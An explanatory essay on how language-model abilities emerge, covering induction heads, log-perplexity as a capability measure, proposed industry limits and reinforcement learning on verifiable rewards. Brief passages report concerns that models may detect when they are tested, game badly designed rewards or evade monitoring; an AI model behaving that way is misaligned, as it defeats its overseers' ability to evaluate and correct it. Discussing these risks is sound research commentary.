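Language models also undergo a sudden change, which involves *induction heads*. These are a type of *attention head*, a component that controls how much each token's prediction draws on each earlier token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it a more likely prediction. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records what came just before each token. Together, the two heads let a model continue a pattern it has encountered only once, in the text it is processing.

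*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once induction heads have formed, a model is much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. But it gets worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because until then "Mrs" has always been followed by "Dursley".

To measure the change, they compared the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, which is easier to predict if the model can use what it has read. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 *nats*, a unit of loss. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability. The change made a visible bump in the overall training loss, which averages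 over all kinds of text.

Induction heads probably cause much of this improvement. Single-layer models normally can't form them, and these models did not show the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough to form the heads, the jump appeared. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context. The evidence for large models is weaker, because it is mostly correlational and some of those models had only 15 snapshots from training.

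The change is even sharper in simpler experiments. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network stayed at 50% accuracy on a task with two possible labels until induction heads formed. Its loss then fell almost to zero, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found a simple rule for the timing in a simplified setting. The training time before the heads form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

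These results don't directly support the claims from 2022. Olsson and colleagues found that large models form induction heads only 1% or 2% of the way through training. They also found that models of different sizes end up with about the same score, so someone who compared only finished models would not see the jump.

### Training the same model many times

Luck links sudden changes during training to sudden differences between model sizes. A *random seed* is a number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they can't see how much the results depend on the seed.

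Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As network size increased, the share that succeeded and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

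Someone who trained one network at each size might therefore see several failures followed by several successes, and conclude that reaching a certain size had produced the ability. With other seeds, the same experiment produced a nearly straight line.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced the right-or-wrong score with the network's loss on the worst token of each answer, so strict marking alone did not produce them. There was also a real minimum size. Networks with a single layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. Above the minimum, some networks succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did.

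The researchers found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the final layers of each in a different way, and trained them further on news articles mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they could not give an answer in the right format. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or higher. This is good evidence that a model can suddenly learn to follow a format, but little evidence about reasoning, since many of the successful copies were barely better than guessing.

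Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed abilities as they appeared during the training of Pythia, a set of open models with saved snapshots. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to supply the next item in a repeating sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did. When a model learned it, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped between one snapshot and the next, at a time that varied with the seed. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

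The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the snapshot from just before it. This gave the earlier model most of the ability, so it had lacked little except attention to the right parts of the input. The snapshots are 1,000 steps apart for most of a 143,000-step training run, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of training.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) suggests that an ability appears suddenly because it needs several parts inside the network, and the last few have to form together since an incomplete set is nearly useless. In tests on Pythia, disabling one part typically left only 17% of the ability, whereas 50% to 83% would have remained if each part contributed separately. This resembles the all-or-nothing arithmetic of pⁿ, but it applies to the network's parts rather than the scoring.

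Dong also used an earlier sign inside the network to estimate when an ability would appear, before the ability showed any improvement. The median error was 5% on six models that he had not used to develop the method. In a separate experiment, Dong held back an ability until later in training. The model took longer to learn the ability after longer delays, and past a certain delay it never learned it. This problem was not visible in the overall loss, which fell smoothly throughout.

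The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than the date when they appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters. Copying usually came first, and multi-step arithmetic came much later. The average correlation between two models' orderings was 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Tasks that combined two skills, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, mostly came after the separate skills.

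### Sudden and unpredictable are different things

Suddenness and unpredictability are separate properties. Water freezes suddenly, but we can predict when from its temperature, while a share price may move only slightly each day and still be impossible to forecast a year ahead. The debate about emergence often treats the two properties as one, partly because the 2022 definition included both.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an exact-match or multiple-choice score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability. Most of the original examples of sudden abilities depended on such scores. But later work has shown that small networks do acquire some abilities abruptly, even by continuous measures. Researchers still don't know whether the most advanced models gain complex reasoning abilities this way, because training dozens of copies of one to find out would be far too expensive.

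Individual abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly if a model learns thousands of small skills at different times. The model may learn each one suddenly, while their average, which is roughly what log-perplexity measures, rises smoothly. A sudden jump in a complex ability would then require either one skill that many others depend on, as with induction heads, or a task that needs all of its parts to work.

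Wei and colleagues showed that extending a flat line of scores can give badly wrong predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a better measure often exists, but they used their smooth curves to explain known results, not to forecast new ones. The successful predictions since then mostly concern small models and simple abilities that researchers already knew how to look for.

The 2026 leaps in mathematics were also measured with all-or-nothing scoring, so they fit either steady improvement or a sudden change in the models. A record of how many steps were correct in each earlier failed attempt would help tell the two apart.

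## Can steady progress in text prediction foretell new abilities?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", arguing that a single number, log-perplexity, largely describes what OpenAI's models can do. He also thinks researchers can use it to anticipate abilities that nobody is testing for yet. AI companies rarely reveal such figures, but he gave them for 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5.

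### How to calculate log-perplexity

If a model gives the N true tokens of an unseen text probabilities of p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05 to four consecutive tokens. Its log-perplexity is about 1.0, and three-quarters of that comes from the last token, the one it predicted worst. Once a model predicts the easy tokens well, it can improve much further only by getting better at the hard ones.

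Pachocki does not give the base of his logarithms. Machine-learning researchers normally use natural ones, as in the definition of perplexity in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). On that assumption, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to the model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics, makes each true token typically 1.16 times as probable. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the gains multiply:

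e^(100 × 0.15) = e^15 ≈ 3.3 million

A typical 100-token passage is therefore about 3.3 million times more likely under the newer model. (With base-2 logarithms, the factor would be about 33,000.) The same improvement looks modest when the models' predictions are used to compress text. A compression program gives few bits to expected tokens and many to surprising ones, and the newer model would make the compressed file only 16% smaller. Neither the change in likelihood nor the change in file size measures how much more the newer model can do.

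### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The table also shows the typical probability of the true next token, which is e raised to the negative of the log-perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
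| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model used on open problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The mathematical results are his main example of a sudden change. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

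Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that prompting and post-training draw them out. GPT-4, for example, was good enough at chain-of-thought reasoning to make it worth training models to reason at length. If he is right, log-perplexity should show roughly when new abilities become possible, even if developers need another year or two to use them.

### Thresholds in smaller models

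Better evidence that abilities begin at particular values of the loss comes from much smaller models. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests and repeated these during training for the three main models, which let them compare a small model late in its training with a large one early on.

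Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions and the English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. On these, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores gradually climbed.

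Strict marking did not create this threshold. On the exam questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat until about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only as far as 0.75. In the version that Du and colleagues used, which adds up the squared errors on all four options, that is the score for giving each option a probability of 25%:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

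Before the threshold, then, the models were learning to be less confident in their guesses, but their guesses were no better.

Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are simply harder. Learning the answer format, which explained some sudden gains on multiple-choice exams in other experiments, does not explain this case very well, because one of the reading tests used a similar format and improved from the start, and the arithmetic problems are not multiple-choice.

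Their result also helps explain why Wei and colleagues found abilities appearing at different sizes in different models. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss L of a model with N parameters roughly follows a simple curve:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, the model needs at least this many parameters:

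N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Training on more text lowers the loss at a given size, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. Under the formula, a small error in estimating the threshold also leads to a large error in the predicted model size. If α were 0.1 and the threshold were 10% closer to L∞ than expected, the model would need nearly three times as many parameters as predicted.

So Pachocki has good reason to watch the loss rather than model size. But Du and colleagues found the threshold only by training models past it. Someone whose models had only reached a loss of 2.3 could not have predicted from the models' exam scores that anything would change at 2.2. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not have new thresholds of this kind.

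### Nobody labelled the scale in advance

That problem is worse for the abilities in OpenAI's table. In a reply quoted by Zvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki agrees that the thresholds were not at all clear beforehand. He wrote the labels after seeing what the models could do. Anyone could label a calendar the same way, with conversation at 2022 and famous theorems at 2026.

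Zvi makes a related point about the mathematics results. He does not doubt Pachocki's account, but lower log-perplexity may not have caused them, since almost everything about AI models improves over time. The model at 0.76 could have had better post-training or more test-time compute than its predecessors. A fairer test would give base models at, say, 0.82 and 0.76 the same post-training, then set them the same problems with the same budget. Du and colleagues came closer to this because they could vary a model's size while holding its loss constant, but they studied only base models and much easier questions.

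A model can also make an important improvement that barely affects its average loss. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports sudden changes in the loss on individual texts that do not show in the overall loss. A model could therefore become much better at a rare kind of reasoning while its average loss on ordinary code barely changes.

A model can have lower log-perplexity than another and still make fewer correct predictions. Suppose two models each choose between two options. The first is right 70% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 70%, so its log-perplexity is 0.61. The second is right 75% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 95%. Its log-perplexity is higher, at 0.79, because confident errors add heavily to the total. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* makes the general point that a more confident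 model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

### Almost three years in which the number barely moved

Zvi points out that GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, have similar log-perplexities, even though reasoning improved greatly between them. If he is reading the chart correctly, then apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training.

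In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's own loss curve and compared both companies' figures with capability scores more exactly. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, lists several of his numbers, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

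| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while log-perplexity fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

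Pachocki had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning adds much ability without reducing perplexity. He could reply that o3 drew out abilities that GPT-4o's pretraining had already created. That may well be true, but it makes the metric less useful for forecasting, because nobody could have told from the 0.904 figure in 2024 how much more ability better post-training would draw out.

### Is the shape of the curve real?

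A steep fall in 2026 follows the flat stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI says it held out only a small amount of data.

The choice of data could distort such a curve. Pachocki notes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Similarly, if OpenAI trained its recent models on much more code like its own, their performance on this test could improve more than their general abilities.

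Log-perplexity also depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's log-perplexity on it is 0.91, for a total surprise of 910. If another tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens and the total stays the same, log-perplexity rises to 0.96, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to Zvi, some people worry that the chart does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer tokens. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress after GPT-4, but it would not cause the fall in 2026.

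Dividing the total surprise by the length of the file removes this problem:

bits per byte = total surprise in bits / number of bytes in the text

A byte is roughly one character of code. *Parameter Golf*, by the blogger leon2k2k2k, describes a model-building contest that used bits per byte, a measure on which a model that gives every possible byte equal probability scores exactly 8. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested that companies report this measure. For now, Microsoft's new base model can be compared directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. Microsoft's model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

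Anthropic's curve is probably the best evidence that the recent fall in loss is not just an artefact, since Anthropic trains different models on different data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The independent researcher Sebastian Raschka had already taken OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

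### What Pachocki expects next

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects that, by then, the main methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often detect that they are being tested or trained.

That point may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the earlier one.

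How big a step this would be depends on the lowest possible log-perplexity, which nobody knows. It can't be zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the gap to the minimum if the minimum is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

He is more worried about AI making discoveries in pretraining itself. He thinks an avalanche of them, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. Better models might find those ideas, which would lower the loss, and the resulting models might find more. Pachocki attributes most of the drop in loss in 2026 to long-term research and spending on compute, but AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's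 newest models.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, which Pachocki partly concedes. A computer can check a finished proof, but researchers have to test an idea about pretraining by training models, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. The need for experiments could therefore slow progress even if AI produced good ideas very quickly.

### Should companies agree on a limit?

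Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would then repeat the process with further limits. One possible condition is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki gave neither a value for the first limit nor a date.

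A limit on log-perplexity has one advantage over a limit on training compute, which is that it also accounts for improvements in data and algorithms. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a compute limit set at that level would have missed them.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also manipulate the number, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. IT之家 reports that he would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring,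 and outside auditors based at the companies. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

Developers would still have to choose a value, and the past thresholds would help little. A limit of 0.80 would have come before AI's recent results in mathematics, but people know this only because OpenAI went past it.

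## How does training a model to reason produce new abilities?

OpenAI's o3 is barely better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but it scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the difference probably comes from training the model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

Researchers already knew that language models solve problems better when they write out the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM a prompt containing eight worked examples with every step written out, and the model answered new problems in the same format. Without further training, the largest PaLM set a record on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, beating a GPT-3 system that used a second model to choose among its answers.

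### Why writing out the steps helps

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately can therefore do only a fixed number of calculations in sequence, however hard the question is. If it writes out its working first, each token becomes input for the next, so it can build on earlier results. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 60,000 layers of calculation in sequence.

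Some problems need long sequences of this kind. To follow a card through a series of shuffles, for example, the model has to apply each shuffle to the result of the previous one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without written working, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that a shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve, but with T steps of working it can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), working adds little to the range of problems a transformer can solve if it grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, and much more if it grows in proportion to that length.

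These theorems show what a transformer could compute with the right internal numbers. Training still has to find those numbers.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one or a test passes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of training chatbots on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI never published its full training method for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

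DeepSeek started with a base model and gave it no worked examples. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its working and its answer in the right format, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

The training process then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

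advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers slightly more probable and those in the wrong answers slightly less probable, with limits on how much the model can change in one update. The updated model then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

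Rare successes have the largest effect. If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are right, each gets only +0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

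The score also jumped at step 8,200, because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Anyone who saw only the scores might have thought the model had gained a new ability.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore gave R1 several more stages of training, including one on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

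### Longer working and more attempts

Reasoning models made test-time compute much more useful. When OpenAI introduced o1, it showed that accuracy rose steadily as the model used more compute on each question, but each equal gain required multiplying the compute. A model that writes thirty times as much per question costs roughly thirty times as much to run.

Another way to use more compute is to have the model answer each problem many times and take the most common answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

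Voting can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model chooses the right one 45% of the time. A majority vote among 101 independent attempts will be right about 16% of the time. If the model improves to 55%, the vote will be right about 84% of the time.

If a computer can check the answers, a model needs only one correct attempt among many. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small reasoning model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. It got 23% right with one attempt and 33% with a vote among 16 attempts, but at least one of the 16 was right on 43% of the problems. A proof checker could pick out those correct attempts, which is partly why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

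### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or just makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. Most of them test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So a base model that seems unable to solve a problem may solve it occasionally.

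Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared many models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better with one attempt. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Zhang and colleagues later found almost the same pattern on 120 AIME problems, though their base model only drew level:

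| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training can make a model worse at large k, when it gets many attempts at each problem, even as its single-attempt score rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. It will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average single-attempt score rises from 5% to 45%, but it can solve only one of the problems. In one of Yue's training runs, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

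Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave high probabilities to the trained models' answers, which suggests that the base models could have written similar ones. They concluded that the training makes models find solutions more efficiently but does not give them new ways of reasoning. *Distillation*, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, did let models solve more problems even at large k.

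One objection is that a base model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and concludes that the training does encourage correct reasoning. But guessing can't explain all of Yue's results. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

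### Small changes with large effects

If a model already has an ability, a small change in its behaviour might be enough to bring it out. Zhang and colleagues let a base model write its own answers but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Just forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it.

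The trained model's other behaviors were harder to copy. It wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score from 10% to about 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training might make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, so that it writes "Wait" in the right places.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a better way of choosing among a base model's possible answers can match reinforcement learning without any training. Zhang and colleagues found that this method helped somewhat on the easier MATH-500 test but gave no consistent gain on AIME. So on hard problems, the trained model's choices seem to contain information that is difficult to get from the base model alone.

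A more controlled experiment supports the view that training mostly selects among existing methods. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught copies of a small model to do arithmetic with scrambled symbols. One copy learned to work forwards from the start of a problem, another to work backwards from the end, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three initially scored about 80%. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on longer problems, and none developed a new method. The first two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the third reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem.

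### How training can go beyond the base model

The advantage formula suggests why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble creating new abilities. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the others. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

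They got around this by showing models a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of their ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method is partly distillation, since the teacher supplied some of the new ideas, but it needed only a few examples.

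Partial credit can also get a model to start learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have learned it in pretraining. A small Qwen model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with an all-or-nothing reward, given only when a program passed every test, didn't help. The researchers then gave the model credit for each test its program passed, before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test, and then that share suddenly rose to almost 100%.

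Many studies test whether models can gain new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model to apply individual functions to a piece of text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the result of another. The model could then handle combinations it had never practised, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that required both.

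The two results probably differ because the models practised different tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert and delete items in various data structures. Practising single operations did not reliably improve performance on sequences of operations, but practising sequences improved both. In the later experiments in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning alone scored below 3% on chains of four text functions. After a warm-up on combined functions, models scored 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores to between 50% and 61%.

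*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models gain new abilities by getting better at the steps they can already do. Because errors compound, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 20% of the time has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time in a single attempt.

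### An experiment where every step is visible

Nobody can be sure what was in an ordinary language model's pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. The model learned rules for replacing one group of letters with another, then practised reducing long strings to a single letter. The harder problems took too many steps to fit within the length limit.

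With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none of those at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combined several rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread around step 5,000 and became more common than single rules at about step 12,500.

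The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions. Adding more reductions without such runs was not enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits. The model correctly used one shortcut on seven of nine test circuits, even though its training had never demonstrated or required it.

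This is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. But the length limit determined which problems counted as beyond the base model. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time.

The dispute is partly about how many attempts a base model should get before we conclude that it lacks an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program typing at random would write a correct proof given an astronomically large number of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model reliably solve problems that it already solved occasionally. But with suitable practice problems or a little help at the start, it can teach a model to find solutions that the base model practically never would.

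Most of this evidence comes from small models and fairly short training runs. In a talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues reported that their result also held for Magistral Medium, a stronger reasoning model from 2025. They limited their conclusion, however, to the methods then used in open research. The leading companies have not published comparable tests of their own models.

### How suddenly could the next gain arrive?

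If training mainly brings out existing ability, the next gain could be fast but should be predictable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that choosing between known methods improved scores quickly. A model that goes from solving a problem 1% of the time to 90% would seem to have gained a new ability, but testing the base model with 256 attempts per problem would have revealed most of that ability beforehand. Some developers already run such tests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses many attempts per problem because base models' results vary widely and some models solve hard problems only occasionally.

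Gains of this kind also end once the trained model can solve on its first attempt nearly everything its base model could solve in hundreds of attempts. Further progress then depends on a better base model or a different kind of training. In 2025, that limit was still far away. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms, and each produced a model whose single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts (pass@256).

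If training creates abilities, there may be much less warning. Sun's model failed all 128 attempts before training, and its score stayed near zero for hundreds of training steps before rising suddenly. More detailed measurements can give earlier warning. In Abdulsalam's experiment, the shortcuts began to spread thousands of steps before they became the model's main method. But the researchers could count the shortcuts only because they knew every rule of the language.

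Steady progress in pretraining could also cause a sudden gain in the trained model, even if neither stage does anything unusual. The link is the share of questions from which reinforcement learning can learn:

| Base model's chance per attempt | Groups of 16 answers with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |

A new base model that raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1% will still fail almost every time on an ordinary test. But it gives reinforcement learning about ninety times as many groups of attempts that contain a success, and each success makes the next one more likely. A change that hardly anyone noticed in the base model could therefore lead to an enormous improvement in the trained model.

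Something like this may have happened with the open problems that OpenAI's models began to solve in 2026. That would fit Pachocki's view that pretraining creates abilities and later training brings them out. OpenAI could check by giving its successive base models thousands of attempts at each of the same problems and seeing whether the success rate was already rising before the solutions began to appear.

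## Has progress sped up, and was there a break in the trend?

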